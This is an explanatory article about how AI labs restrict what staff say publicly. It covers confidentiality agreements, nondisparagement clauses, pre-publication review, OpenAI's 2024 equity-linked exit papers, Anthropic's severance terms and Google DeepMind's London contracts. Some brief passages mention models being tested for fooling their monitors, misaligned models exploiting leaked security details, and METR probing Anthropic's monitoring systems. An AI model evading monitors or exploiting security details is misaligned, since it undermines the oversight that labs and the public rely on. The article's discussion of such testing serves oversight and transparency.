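# Communications review, message discipline and nondisparagement agreements at AI labs

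## What an AI lab can forbid its staff to say

AI labs are the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence systems, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Like most technology companies, they limit what employees may tell the public about their work. Some limits are in contracts that staff sign when they join or leave. Others are approval procedures, agreed wording for interviews, or the risk that a critic's career will suffer. Staff at several labs have objected that these limits keep information about dangers from the public, and the dispute continues. Wilkins (2026), in *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth*, reported growing frustration among Google DeepMind's London employees in November.

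### Why outsiders depend on the people inside

Once a model is on sale, people outside the lab can learn about it from users' complaints, academic tests, and the journalists and rivals who look for its faults. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) points out that information about a model used only in-house comes out only when the company chooses to release it. The paper contrasts this with nuclear plants, where government inspectors work on site with live monitoring data. In-house models also tend to have fewer safeguards and more access. For example, a lab may let one write code for the lab's own systems or start the training of another model.

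*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) lists what outsiders would need to know, including how long in-house models work without a human steering them, what share of changes to the training system a human expert reviews, and whether anyone has tried to get a model to fool its monitors. The gap between what outsiders know and what they would need to know may widen if labs stop releasing their most capable models. In interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), 20 researchers gave a clear answer on whether labs would release models capable of AI research. Half expected labs to keep them internal, and only 20% expected a public release. This is a forecast from a small group, and some participants saw pressures against keeping models internal, including leaks by insiders.

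Safety tests are a little more visible, because labs usually publish results alongside a new model. But *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) found it unclear whether labs assess in-house models in the same way. Published results also don't show whether a lab kept its own rules. By May 2025 twelve companies had published safety frameworks, documents that set out how they will keep catastrophic risks to an acceptable level. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) observes that the people who carry out a framework know far more about compliance than anyone else does. Board members and employees on other projects may know little more than the public.

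Release decisions are even harder to see from outside. Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's safety framework, the chief executive and one other officer make the final judgement on each risk report. They then send the report, with the internal feedback on it, to the board and to a separate trust. The public gets an edited version. Outsiders will probably have to learn what internal critics objected to from someone who was there.

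In June 2024, thirteen current and former lab employees, most of them from OpenAI and six of them anonymous, published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that labs had only weak duties to inform governments and none to inform civil society, which left staff "among the few people who can hold them accountable". The signatories had a personal stake, but independent researchers describe the same gap. California and New York have since passed laws requiring labs to send regulators summaries of the risks from in-house use of their models. Kwon and Casper note that these summaries are confidential, omit the underlying test data and are not independently checked.

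Labs sometimes give outsiders access. Charnock and colleagues cite David Rein of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, who spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring systems and found several new weaknesses. The lab must agree to such visits, and it sets the terms.

### Five kinds of limit

A **confidentiality agreement**, or NDA, is a contract that forbids an employee from disclosing the employer's non-public information, whether or not it is flattering. Google's Code of Conduct, last updated in January 2024, illustrates the difference between public and non-public information with the example of an employee whose friend at a non-profit wants a better search ranking. Sharing tips from public articles is unlikely to be a problem, but sharing tips that are not publicly known "definitely would be".

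The company decides what to label confidential and can define the term broadly. SHRM, a professional body for human resources staff, described a case in which Google dismissed an employee for breaking its confidentiality guidelines. The employee sued, alleging that the guidelines were too broad and that Google had prohibited workers from speaking to the press. Google revised the guidelines in 2017, and the case ended in a proposed settlement worth about $20 to $70 to each of some 100,000 employees. A settlement does not establish that the employee was right, but the number of employees included suggests how many people a single definition of confidential information can bind.

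A **nondisparagement clause** is a contract term that forbids criticising the company, even on the basis of public facts. An employee bound by one may praise the lab's latest published paper but not call it weak. The clause can appear in a new employee's contract or in a **general release**, a document in which a departing employee gives up legal claims against the employer and sometimes agrees to further terms.

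Money can make a nondisparagement agreement hard to refuse. Lab employees often hold **vested equity**, a share in the company's value that they have already earned. If the company is private, they may be able to sell that equity only in a **tender offer**, an organised sale to approved buyers. A company that controls access to the sale therefore keeps some leverage over people who left years ago. OpenAI's staff held their equity as **profit participation units (PPUs)** before the company's 2025 restructuring, and until 2024 its exit papers put that equity at risk for anyone who refused to sign.

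**Pre-publication review** means that a paper, talk, interview or post needs the company's approval before it appears. In its code of conduct, Google tells staff to check with their manager and Corporate Communications before they accept a speaking engagement on the company's behalf. The rules for personal posts are looser. These posts must not disclose confidential information or give the impression that the writer speaks for Google. But Google also advises staff to consult two fuller policies before any external communication, so a cautious employee may well ask before posting.

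**Message discipline** is the practice of having everyone in an organisation say the same agreed things in public. It needs no contract, and the communications team supplies the words in advance, whereas a reviewer changes what a researcher has already written. Even if every agreed statement is true, staff can leave an awkward fact out of an interview because it isn't on the list.

People who speak anyway can face informal penalties such as duller projects, slower promotion, colder colleagues and perhaps eventually dismissal. The Raising Concerns Policy that OpenAI (2026) published in January prohibits retaliation, including subtle forms such as deliberately isolating someone, but its definition excludes "honest feedback or performance management". An employee who gets a poor review a month after raising a concern will struggle to tell whether it is retaliation or honest feedback. This uncertainty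 produces a **chilling effect**, in which people keep silent about things they are allowed to say because they are afraid or the rules are unclear. Homewood and colleagues expect some self-censorship even when the company has invited reviewers in to interview staff.

| Limit | What it covers | How long it lasts | What breaking it can cost | Can outsiders see it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality | Non-public information, good or bad | Usually beyond the job | Dismissal, or a lawsuit after leaving | They know it exists, but not what it hides |
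| Nondisparagement | Criticism, whatever the source | As the contract provides, sometimes for life | A claim for damages; in some contracts, equity | Often not |
| Pre-publication review | Papers, talks, interviews, posts | Normally the length of the job | Discipline | They see only what passed |
| Agreed messages | Statements about the company and its products | The length of the job | Fewer chances to speak, disfavour | Sometimes, when the wording repeats |
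| Informal penalties | Anything that managers or colleagues resent | No fixed end | Projects, promotion, references, the job | Rarely |

Some of the general rules are public, including Google's code and OpenAI's policy. AIWI, which works on whistleblowing in AI, noted that Anthropic had published its policy on reporting breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy but not its rules for other misconduct. Individual contracts are harder to find out about, partly because a nondisparagement clause can come with a duty to keep the clause itself secret. A former employee under that duty cannot explain why they are silent. Anthropic now promises that any nondisparagement clause it offers will let people reveal that the clause exists and raise safety concerns.

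### One sentence under each limit

Suppose a researcher wants to post online, "The lab rushed its safety tests." The evidence could be internal emails in which managers cut testing from four weeks to one, or it could come entirely from the lab's own publications, whose dates show six days between the finished model and its release. Suppose also that the researcher has signed a confidentiality agreement and a nondisparagement clause, both of which still apply after the job ends.

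The post is for the public, but if a worker reports to a regulator instead, **whistleblower protection** may override the contracts. This is law that shields workers who report specified wrongdoing or danger through specified channels.

| Limit | Current employee, internal documents | Current employee, published documents | Former employee, internal documents | Former employee, published documents |
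|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality | Forbids it | Allows it | Forbids it | Allows it |
| Nondisparagement | Forbids it | Forbids it | Forbids it | **Forbids it** |
| Pre-publication review | May require approval | May require approval | No longer applies | No longer applies |
| Agreed messages | Discourage it | Discourage it | No longer apply | No longer apply |
| Informal penalties | Likely | Likely | Possible | Possible |

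If a current employee's post relies on published dates instead of emails, the confidentiality agreement no longer applies. But the post still criticises the company, departs from the agreed line and annoys the people who decide on promotions. Labs differ on whether personal posts need approval.

Leaving the job removes more restrictions, since a former employee has no manager to ask for approval and no agreed line to keep to. Confidentiality still applies. In the post that introduced its policy, OpenAI (2026) states that current and former employees are still prohibited from revealing trade secrets, except in legally protected disclosures. The researcher with the emails would therefore breach confidentiality by publishing them. Posting the accusation without them would still draw on inside knowledge, and readers would have no way to check it if the lab denied it.

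The former employee who relies on published dates has none of these problems. Old colleagues may become unfriendly, and the lab may decline to work with the person again, but only the nondisparagement clause still forbids the sentence. A lab may choose not to enforce that clause. According to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026), Google says it does not apply its restriction to former employees and has changed new hires' contracts, while researchers want the older agreements changed too.

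Readers lose something here because, although anyone can read the dates, most people don't know whether six days is short. Someone who used to run the tests does know, and can say what a team would have had to skip.

### The case for confidentiality

Labs have good reasons to keep some things secret, and their critics mostly accept this. The signatories of the 2024 letter asked for open criticism "so long as trade secrets and other intellectual property interests are appropriately protected". A training method that was expensive to develop loses much of its value once a rival can copy it. Charnock and colleagues also worry that news of a lab moving much of its computing power to in-house research could push competitors to speed up their own.

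Security is a stronger reason, because the harm falls on people outside the company. Details of a lab's defences help anyone who wants to steal a model or get round its safeguards. Charnock and colleagues say they could also help misaligned AI models, which pursue goals their developers did not intend. Homewood and colleagues give an example from banking, in which an insider at Amazon Web Services spotted a flaw during a security review and later used it to reach Capital One's customer data. Some technical findings are dangerous in themselves, such as a model's instructions for making a weapon. Anthropic's policy allows it to cut material from public risk reports for reasons of public safety, intellectual property, legal obligations and personal privacy, and leaves room for other reasons.

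One reason for labs to review what staff publish is accuracy. A researcher who sees only one part of a project may think a test was rushed when someone else had started it earlier. OpenAI makes a similar point in its policy, which calls the assessment of safety concerns "a high context endeavor". A colleague who checks a draft can catch mistakes, but can also remove true sentences because they are embarrassing, and readers of the finished paper cannot tell which happened.

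These reasons support keeping particular facts secret, but they give much less support to a ban on criticism based on public facts. The best argument a lab could make for such a ban is that readers trust former insiders too much, and that the lab often cannot respond without disclosing something confidential. This is a real difficulty, but it also arises when former insiders praise the lab, and nondisparagement clauses do not restrict praise.

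Secrecy also works better when somebody can check how the company uses it. Anthropic commits to showing its complete risk reports to at least 200 employees, who can object if the public version leaves out too much. This check depends on their willingness to object. The commitment covered all staff with regular clearance until July 2026, when Anthropic narrowed it because some of the material had become too sensitive to share so widely.

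All five limits apply to what people say, which is separate from what they believe. A researcher can stay quiet for years and still think the tests were rushed, while another who repeats the agreed line for long enough may come to believe it. Colleagues and outsiders can base their views of the tests only on what they hear. The contract can show whether a researcher was free to post the sentence, but finding out whether anyone's opinion changed requires evidence of what people thought.

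## OpenAI's exit agreements and the threat to vested equity

From 2019 to 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and warned them that they could lose their equity if they refused. Few outsiders knew, because the same papers required people to keep the terms secret. Kelsey Piper, a journalist at the news site Vox, made the terms public in two reports in May 2024. The first, *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't* (Piper, 2024), appeared on 17 May and described the agreement. The second, published five days later, included copies of the documents.

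### How the papers worked

Most of an OpenAI employee's pay came as equity. Business Insider reported a flat base salary of $300,000 and a yearly grant of about $500,000 in profit participation units. Normally a quarter of a grant vested after one year and the rest vested monthly over the next three. Staff held their units through companies called Aestas. OpenAI's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023) set the rules for keeping and selling them. The chief executive, Sam Altman, signed it on 10 April 2023.

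Section 7.5(c) of that agreement gave a departing employee 60 days to sign a general release. If the employee missed the deadline, OpenAI would reduce their units to zero, including vested units, effective the day they left. The employee would also have to return any money OpenAI had paid out on the units since that day.

Section 7.5(c) described the release only as a waiver of legal claims. But the release had to be "in form and substance acceptable to the Company", which let OpenAI choose the wording. New recruits had little reason to expect a ban on criticism, and those who noticed the 60-day line seem to have given it little thought.

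Employees encountered the ban when they resigned. The exit papers (OpenAI, 2024) opened with a letter that confirmed the resignation and repeated the 60-day rule. In the General Release, the employee first gave up claims over unpaid bonuses, discrimination, retaliation and much else, then made two promises with no end date.

In paragraph 14, the employee agreed not to make "disparaging, defamatory, libelous, or derogatory statements" about OpenAI to any third party in a manner "reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation". The ban also protected OpenAI's officers, directors, employees and investors. It had no exception for true statements or public facts. The employee could still obey a court order or use certain rights under US labour law, but had to notify OpenAI's human resources department of any court order. A former researcher might argue that criticism of a testing method was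 meant to improve the tests and so was not "reasonably calculated to harm" OpenAI's reputation. A private arbitrator would decide such disputes, and the loser would normally pay the winner's legal fees.

The second promise, in paragraph 10, was to keep the terms secret "now and forever". The employee could tell a lawyer, a tax adviser, an accountant and close family, but was liable if any of them told anyone else. Piper reported that even acknowledging that the agreement existed was a violation. The paragraph itself covers only the agreement's terms, so an employee might have been safe saying "I signed something when I left", but not "I'm not allowed to criticise OpenAI", which reveals a term. Paragraph 11 let OpenAI claim damages, take back the equity and recover its legal costs if it could prove that someone had broken either promise.

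The release also became void if the employee did not sign within seven days. The 60-day limit still applied, so an employee who missed the shorter deadline needed OpenAI to send a new offer before the 60 days ran out. Vox quotes an OpenAI representative who, when an employee asked for another week, replied that the release "requires your signature within 7 days". When a second employee asked for two more weeks, OpenAI replied that not signing "could impact your equity" and that it was "just doing things by the book". According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fallout* (2024), a commentary on the affair, OpenAI did extend the deadline when people pushed back, but most did not push for long.

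One former employee declined the first release and found a lawyer. OpenAI then stopped threatening to cancel his units and instead warned that he would "not be eligible to participate in future tender events". Section 7.9 of the Aestas agreement let OpenAI decide who could take part in each tender offer, how much they could sell and at what price. Section 7.2 barred any other transfer without the company's consent. A person shut out of tender offers would therefore still own the units but have no obvious way to turn them into money.

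OpenAI could also buy out a former employee's units at any time for their "Fair Market Value", which Mowshowitz says OpenAI officially put at $0. If it decided in good faith that a holder's membership was "materially adverse" to its interests, it could remove the holder and then cancel their units. Vox described this as a power to cancel the vested equity of anyone OpenAI dismissed. The wording is narrower, but a company could plausibly argue that a prominent critic met the test.

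### Why the threat was unusual

Many companies ask departing employees not to criticise them, but they usually offer severance pay or something else new in exchange, so employees can decline and be no worse off. The only benefit OpenAI's release listed for signing was keeping units that had already vested, which staff regarded as pay they had already earned. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Vox that threatening to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual".

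Before reading Vox's second report, a lawyer who wrote agreements of this kind for a living contacted Mowshowitz to defend OpenAI. The lawyer thought that anyone who receives equity should expect a nondisparagement clause, and that people who sign without advice are themselves to blame. But the lawyer also thought that seven days was far too short, since 21 is more typical and leaves time to consult someone, and that it was unfair to turn a "release of claims" into a lifelong and secret ban on criticism.

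The agreement may also have been legally weak because OpenAI gave nothing new in return. A commenter on *Call for attorneys for OpenAI employees and ex-employees* argued that it was "completely unenforceable", since contract law generally does not let one side add surprise terms without promising something in exchange. The commenter had not seen the contracts or looked into California law, which governs them. A reader commenting on *Articles about recent OpenAI departures* thought that a dispute would depend on what OpenAI had told staff about their equity beforehand. If OpenAI had described the units as pay and had not disclosed the nondisparagement clause, it might have breached its own obligations by taking them back. The US securities regulator later received a complaint as well. A departing employee with a week to decide could not rely on any of this, and would have had to risk the equity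 to test it.

### What a critical post could cost

Suppose that a former researcher has signed the release, holds $2 million of vested equity, and thinks there is a 5% chance of losing it all after posting a criticism of OpenAI. The figures are assumptions, chosen to keep the arithmetic easy. The expected cost of the post is:

5% × $2,000,000 = $100,000

The researcher earns nothing from the post. If it leads to better safety tests, the benefit is spread across everyone who uses or is affected by the models, and the researcher's share is tiny. Some people would post anyway, out of conscience or anger, but they would be accepting a large expected loss. Even at a 1% chance of losing the equity, the expected loss is $20,000, which is still a lot of money to lose over a blog post.

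For someone whose savings are mostly in OpenAI units, the expected cost probably understates the deterrent. Economists often assume that losing half of one's wealth hurts equally at any level of wealth (this is logarithmic utility). Let the $2 million be 85% of what the researcher owns, so that total wealth is about $2.35 million and a forfeiture leaves 15% of it. Facing a 5% risk of that outcome is then as bad as losing a fixed sum for certain:

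$2.35 million × (1 − 0.15^0.05) ≈ $213,000

This is more than double the simple estimate. The risk also builds up for a regular critic, who would face about a 40% chance of forfeiture after ten posts that each carried a separate 5% chance.

The 5% is only the researcher's guess, and there are reasons to put it lower. Under paragraph 11, OpenAI had to establish a breach before it could recover the equity, and news of the case would have been embarrassing. But OpenAI could exclude a former employee from a tender offer without proving a breach, and the exclusion might never have become public. A former employee who could not tell how OpenAI used that power had good reason to be cautious, even if OpenAI never used it.

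If someone refused to sign the release, the rules called for their units to go to zero automatically after 60 days.

### Daniel Kokotajlo's refusal

Daniel Kokotajlo joined OpenAI in 2022 as a governance researcher and resigned two years later. He wrote that he had lost confidence that the company "would behave responsibly around the time of AGI", meaning AI that is generally smarter than humans. He declined to sign the exit papers. TIME's *Daniel Kokotajlo* valued the equity he stood to lose at about $2 million. Kokotajlo found the equity hard to value, but guessed that it was at least 85% of his family's net worth.

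The confidentiality agreement he had signed when he joined still applied, so he could not reveal what he had seen inside. By refusing, he kept the right to give his opinion of OpenAI and to criticise it on the basis of public facts. He was not sure afterwards whether this was worth the sacrifice.

It is also unclear how much he lost. Piper reported that he had to surrender what would probably have become a huge sum. Within a week, OpenAI announced that it had never cancelled anyone's vested units, whether or not they had signed. If that is true, he still owned his, though he may not have been able to sell them. He didn't know any of this when he made his decision, and he must have thought the chance of losing the money was far higher than 5%.

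Mowshowitz credits Kokotajlo's refusal with exposing the practice, since those who had signed could not describe the agreement. He also calls Kokotajlo the first person to refuse, but that may be too strong. A few other former employees later reported that they were under no such agreement, either because they had not signed it or because OpenAI had never offered it.

### People who signed

Outsiders could not easily tell whether a former employee who stayed silent had signed an exit agreement or just had nothing to say. William Saunders resigned from OpenAI in February 2024. He had worked on its Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI much more capable than humans. According to *OpenAI Exodus*, he announced his resignation online without giving a reason, and when someone asked for one he answered "no comment". Someone bound by a secrecy clause might say that, but so might plenty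 of people leaving any job. There was also a public discussion titled *Can you confirm or deny whether you signed any NDA*.

Some of those who had signed described their experience after OpenAI released them. One, who had gone on to evaluate AI models, had assumed that the clause did not cover reasonable or factual criticism, because it seemed absurd that OpenAI would sue someone over a true statement. Money had not been a consideration either, because it had not occurred to this person that OpenAI could take back the equity or block its sale. Signing probably still had some effect, because labs share confidential information with people who evaluate their models, and the evaluator wanted a reputation for keeping agreements. But the evaluator thought that confidentiality duties did more to hold back criticism, as did the fear that a lab would stop collaborating or make life harder for colleagues.

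Another former employee guessed that some signatories had felt quite constrained and that others had never noticed the clause. If so, the expected-cost example fits the first group much better than the second, who couldn't have weighed a penalty they didn't know about.

The former employees who talked to Vox were more worried. Even after Altman apologised, they feared the Aestas agreement gave OpenAI several other ways to retaliate. The difference may be partly due to who was speaking. Anyone willing to discuss OpenAI under their own name within weeks of the release was probably less frightened than average, while people who had gone to a reporter in confidence may have been more frightened, so it is hard to infer much about the typical signatory from either group.

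### The leadership's explanations

OpenAI first responded publicly that it had never cancelled vested equity and would not do so if people refused to sign. Sources close to the company told Piper that, as they understood it, this was a change of policy. When she asked the spokesperson whether the policy had changed, the spokesperson replied, "This statement reflects reality."

Altman apologised the next day, 18 May. He repeated that OpenAI had never clawed back anyone's vested equity, but acknowledged that its exit documents had contained a provision about "potential equity cancellation". He took the blame and wrote, "i did not know this was happening and i should have". Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision had been there since 2019. "The team did catch this ~month ago," he wrote, and he took responsibility for it not being caught sooner.

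The documents that Vox published carry the signatures of several executives.

| Document | Signed by | What it provided |
|---|---|---|
| Aestas agreement, April 2023 | Sam Altman, chief executive | Cancellation of units without a release in 60 days; control over who may sell |
| Exit letter, 2024 | Diane Yoon, vice-president of people, and Jason Kwon, as general counsel | Notice that the employee must sign a release to keep vested units |
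| General Release, 2024 | Brad Lightcap, chief operating officer | Lifelong nondisparagement and secrecy, in return for units already vested |

These signatures are most awkward for Kwon. The short exit letter plainly states that a departing employee must sign a release to keep vested units. Kwon said his team had been slow to catch the provision, but did not claim that he had never seen it. It is hard to see what the team still had to catch once he had signed that letter as general counsel. Perhaps he knew that staff had to sign a release but had not considered what else the release contained, which would be a serious oversight for the company's top lawyer.

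Altman's signature is weaker evidence. Section 7.5(c) is on page 51 of a dense corporate agreement and does not mention nondisparagement, and chief executives sign many things they have not read closely. Mowshowitz also quotes people who argued in Altman's defence that a shrewd person would never have set up the arrangement on purpose, because exposure was so likely. He gives such arguments little weight and thinks company lawyers do not slip in a clause this unusual without asking. When Vox asked how the terms could have got into the agreement without Altman's knowledge, OpenAI did not answer directly. Altman did approve the power to cancel vested equity, at least on paper, but it is harder to establish how much he knew about OpenAI's use of it on departing staff.

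By Mowshowitz's account, OpenAI said that it noticed the threat to vested equity in February 2024 and started updating its papers in April. Yet Lightcap's signature was on exit papers with the old language as late as 29 April, and OpenAI was still holding people to the seven-day deadline that spring. Even on OpenAI's own timetable, departing employees kept receiving the threat for about two months after someone at the company had noticed it.

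OpenAI's claim that it never took anyone's vested equity may well be true. The former employees in Vox's second report describe threats and pressure, but none describes an actual cancellation. However, people who signed kept their equity, so one would expect few cancellations if the threat worked.

### The release letters of 23 May 2024

On 23 May OpenAI wrote to former employees that it "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any vested units", whether or not they had signed an exit agreement. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that OpenAI was releasing "a majority" of former employees from their nondisparagement clauses. OpenAI also said that it would remove nondisparagement from its standard exit papers.

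OpenAI sent at least two versions of the letter. In one, it wrote that it "does not intend to enforce the Agreement", which seems to cover the whole release, including the secrecy clause. In another, it released the person from the nondisparagement clause and from a promise not to recruit OpenAI's staff, without mentioning any other terms.

A former employee who had worked at OpenAI in 2017 received the narrower letter and wanted to say so publicly. But the secrecy clause still applied, and announcing the release would have revealed that a nondisparagement agreement had existed. The person wrote to human resources and got permission before speaking. The 2024 version of the release could have caused the same problem, because under its paragraph 19, waiving one provision does not waive any other. Some people who were free to criticise OpenAI may therefore not have said so. Others began compiling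 a list of former staff who were not known to be free to speak.

A commenter on *OpenAI Fallout* suspected that OpenAI had not sent release letters to prominent safety researchers, who would then have been unable to complain. This now looks unlikely. About half a dozen former employees who had talked to a reporter before the release all later confirmed that they had received a letter, and they had no obvious trait in common that would have led OpenAI to favour them. Some people who had signed agreements before 2019 did not get a letter, but human resources released those who asked.

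It was less clear how far the letters bound OpenAI. Mowshowitz pointed out that a company that does not "intend" to enforce a contract can change its mind. The release could be changed only "by a writing signed by the Parties", and the letters came from OpenAI alone. Still, OpenAI would have found it very hard to justify suing a former employee after telling the press that it was releasing people from their nondisparagement obligations.

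Exclusion from tender offers was a more practical worry. OpenAI had promised not to cancel anyone's units, but its message did not mention the company's power to stop people from selling them. OpenAI told Vox that former employees had always been able to sell at the same price "regardless of where they work", and that it did not expect this to change. That assurance did not mention people who criticised OpenAI or refused to sign a release, and Vox's report called for a commitment that neither would keep anyone out of a sale. Mowshowitz advised former staff to sell at the next opportunity.

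OpenAI also made an exception for mutual agreements, in which the company had promised not to criticise the employee either. There is a case for this, since an employee who negotiated that promise may want it to stay in force, and OpenAI could hardly be expected to stay bound if the employee was not. But the employees with enough bargaining power to get a mutual clause tend to be the senior ones, who know most about how the leadership makes decisions. Mowshowitz thought that Dario Amodei, who had left OpenAI and now ran Anthropic, might have a mutual agreement.

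## Nondisparagement clauses at Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Within weeks of OpenAI's release letters, a former Anthropic employee disclosed that he too had promised not to criticise his old employer. In November 2026 the Washington Post reported that some Google DeepMind staff in London had made a similar promise when they joined. Anthropic says it never tied its clauses to vested equity, and no report suggests that Google did. The two cases therefore show better than OpenAI's what a nondisparagement clause does without the threat of losing vested equity.

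### Anthropic's severance agreements

In mid-2024 Oliver Habryka, who runs the discussion site LessWrong, wrote there that Anthropic had offered at least one employee a significant financial incentive to promise never to criticise the company or mention the promise. He could not show evidence because his information was private. Neel Nanda, who studies the inner workings of AI models and had left Anthropic in mid-2022 after six months, soon confirmed the claim in *Neel Nanda's Shortform*, writing that he had signed such an agreement for a cash payment. He later published its main terms.

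Each side had agreed not to make "any disparaging or untrue remark" about the other, so even a true remark could be a breach if it was disparaging. The clause had exceptions for whistleblowing under UK employment law and for reports to the police or a regulator, but not for blog posts or interviews. A second clause required both sides to keep the "terms and existence" of the agreement secret, so Nanda could not have told readers that it restricted his public criticism of Anthropic.

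Nanda was treated much better than the people leaving OpenAI. He had no equity to lose, and the payment was new money. Anthropic also paid for an independent lawyer, who negotiated some changes. Even so, he did not contest the nondisparagement clause or seriously consider walking away, and he later thought he had undervalued his freedom to speak. Even people with good legal advice may not think hard about this clause when they sign.

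After Habryka's post, Nanda asked Anthropic to release him from his nondisparagement agreement, and it did. He then wrote that he was broadly a fan of the company and would seriously consider going back. His biggest criticism was that Anthropic might be worsening the race between labs and had not clearly explained how its policy on this had changed. The agreement had covered even criticism this mild for two years, though he might not have published it any sooner without the clause.

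Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, conceded in a reply on LessWrong that Anthropic had put nondisparagement terms in its severance agreements by default, and in some employment contracts outside the United States. He wrote that this routine use conflicted with the company's mission, and that Anthropic had been removing the terms from its standard agreements since 1 June. He said that anyone who had signed could now say so, and that Anthropic would not enforce the clause against people who raised safety concerns.

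Readers found several problems with McCandlish's statement. He had expressed regret that some agreements were "unclear" about whether people could disclose the clause, but Nanda's agreement clearly prohibited him from doing so. When Habryka pressed the point, McCandlish answered that Anthropic was "not claiming" it had never offered a confidential nondisparagement agreement, which came close to admitting that it had.

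Anthropic began changing its paperwork nine days after OpenAI's release letters, so it had probably noticed that its terms resembled OpenAI's, but it told the public only after Habryka's post. The concession was also limited, because a former employee who wanted to criticise something other than safety, such as the company's business conduct, still had to ask human resources in writing for a release.

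It is not clear how many people had signed, and Anthropic has not published a number. One employee who left in June 2023 said that Anthropic had never offered them such an agreement. Companies usually offer severance to people they dismiss or lay off, so many of those who resigned may never have seen the clause.

Companies have reasonable grounds for clauses like these, but they could get most of the same protection from a promise not to discuss the dismissal. Such a promise would leave a former employee free to give an opinion, years later, about the company's latest model. Dismissals are often bitter, and a company that answers a former employee's complaints may have to reveal private details about that person or others. Paying for silence avoids the argument, and keeping the sum secret stops the next person from demanding the same. One startup founder said in the LessWrong discussion that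 both severance templates they had received, one from an investor and one from a law firm, included nondisparagement and secrecy clauses.

### The promise in the Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic made a formal promise about employee agreements in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), which took effect that October and was the first revision of the company's safety framework after the dispute. Anthropic rewrote the whole document in February 2026 and has amended it four times since. The promise remains as item 5 of the governance section in version 3.4, which Anthropic listed as current when it updated its policy page on 2 December 2026.

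Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) commits the company not to bind current, former or prospective staff to nondisparagement terms that might "impede or discourage" public warnings about safety. The word "discourage" makes this stronger than a promise not to sue, since a clause can deter people from speaking without legally forbidding it. Anthropic may still offer nondisparagement clauses, but they must allow people to raise safety concerns and to disclose that the clauses exist.

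The item does not define a safety concern. A former employee who says Anthropic cut short a test for biological weapons is clearly raising one, but it is less clear whether someone who objects to the company's lobbying, investors or military customers is doing so. The item concerns what Anthropic will impose from now on, so people who signed an old agreement and have not obtained a full release have to rely mainly on what McCandlish wrote in 2024.

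Anthropic's board must approve any change to the policy after consulting the company's separate trust, and Anthropic has to publish the new version, with a record of the differences, by the day it takes effect. Staff who see a forbidden clause in a draft contract can report it anonymously. In March 2026, Anthropic published new reporting rules that let employees ask informally whether something breaches the policy.

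### Google DeepMind's London contracts

On 3 November 2026, the Washington Post reported that some London staff had contracts that barred them from criticising Google even after they left. Many had signed the clause as a condition of getting the job, Wilkins noted in a summary of the story. The newspaper had read one employment contract and interviewed two current employees, who stayed anonymous because they feared retaliation, according to International Business Times' *Google AI Researchers Want Google to Remove Contract Clauses* (2026).

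Dozens of employees joined a discussion group that staff had organised about the clause. Some compared the clause to George Orwell's *1984*. The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks* reported that employees also petitioned their managers to remove it from existing contracts. The headline is slightly misleading, because the dispute is over nondisparagement. Researchers would still have to keep Google's secrets if the company removed that clause.

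Google replied that it does not enforce the restriction against former employees and that it has changed the terms for new hires. A spokesperson said, "We've always encouraged an open dialogue about safety and responsibility." Google has not changed the older contracts, so longer-serving employees, who probably know more, may be under a restriction that does not apply to their newer colleagues.

The dispute accelerated after Sofia Liguori, a research engineer at DeepMind in the UK, resigned and gave an interview to the BBC about Google's military work. She had already voiced doubts while working there. International Business Times UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'* quotes her telling Bloomberg that the company had answered workers' concerns by encouraging them to trust the leadership, and that "it's all left very broad". Biddle's *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*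 (2026) stresses that Liguori left over current military contracts, not speculative fears of an AI apocalypse.

How much she influenced her colleagues is uncertain. Ette Media's *'Public still unaware of Google’s complicity'* (2026), an interview with her, credits her in its headline with inspiring other employees to fight the clause, but an outlet may overstate the importance of its own guest. She was also not the only critic that autumn. Slashdot's *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (2026) quotes a BBC report based on accounts from several DeepMind workers, some of whom had recently resigned. Researchers had also left OpenAI and Anthropic with public warnings. Still, seeing a former colleague on the BBC could well have made people check what they had signed.

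Her case also shows the weak point in Anthropic's promise. If an Anthropic engineer with a nondisparagement clause resigned over a military contract, the company could argue that the objection was political and not about safety, and the engineer would have to guess whether it would do so.

### How the terms compare with OpenAI's

| | OpenAI, until May 2024 | Anthropic, until mid-2024 | Google DeepMind, older London contracts |
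|---|---|---|---|
| When people signed | On leaving | On leaving, with severance; on joining, in some contracts outside the US | On joining |
| What they got for it | Equity they had already earned | New money, in Nanda's case | The job |
| Was the clause secret? | Yes | Yes, in at least some agreements | No secrecy term reported |
| What backed it | Loss of equity, exclusion from sales, damages | An ordinary claim for breach of contract | An ordinary claim for breach of contract, and discipline for current staff |
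| What the company has done since | Dropped it and released most former staff | Dropped it as standard; promised exceptions for safety | Dropped it for new hires only |

OpenAI's terms were the harshest. Besides the threat to their equity, people who signed took on unlimited personal liability for later harm to the company, according to *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*. Anthropic's severance deal, whose worst feature was its secrecy, was closer to a normal bargain because someone who refused it lost only money they had not yet earned.

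DeepMind's clause looks mild beside these, but employees agree to it when they are poorly placed to judge it. A departing researcher knows what they might want to criticise and can weigh that against the money, while a new recruit doesn't yet know, is pleased about the job, and has a long contract to read. The recruit can refuse only by turning down the job or by bargaining over a clause that seems unlikely ever to matter. A clause in the employment contract can also bind people who resign, whereas a severance clause binds only those who accept severance. DeepMind's version may therefore cover a larger share of its staff than Anthropic's did, though neither company has given figures.

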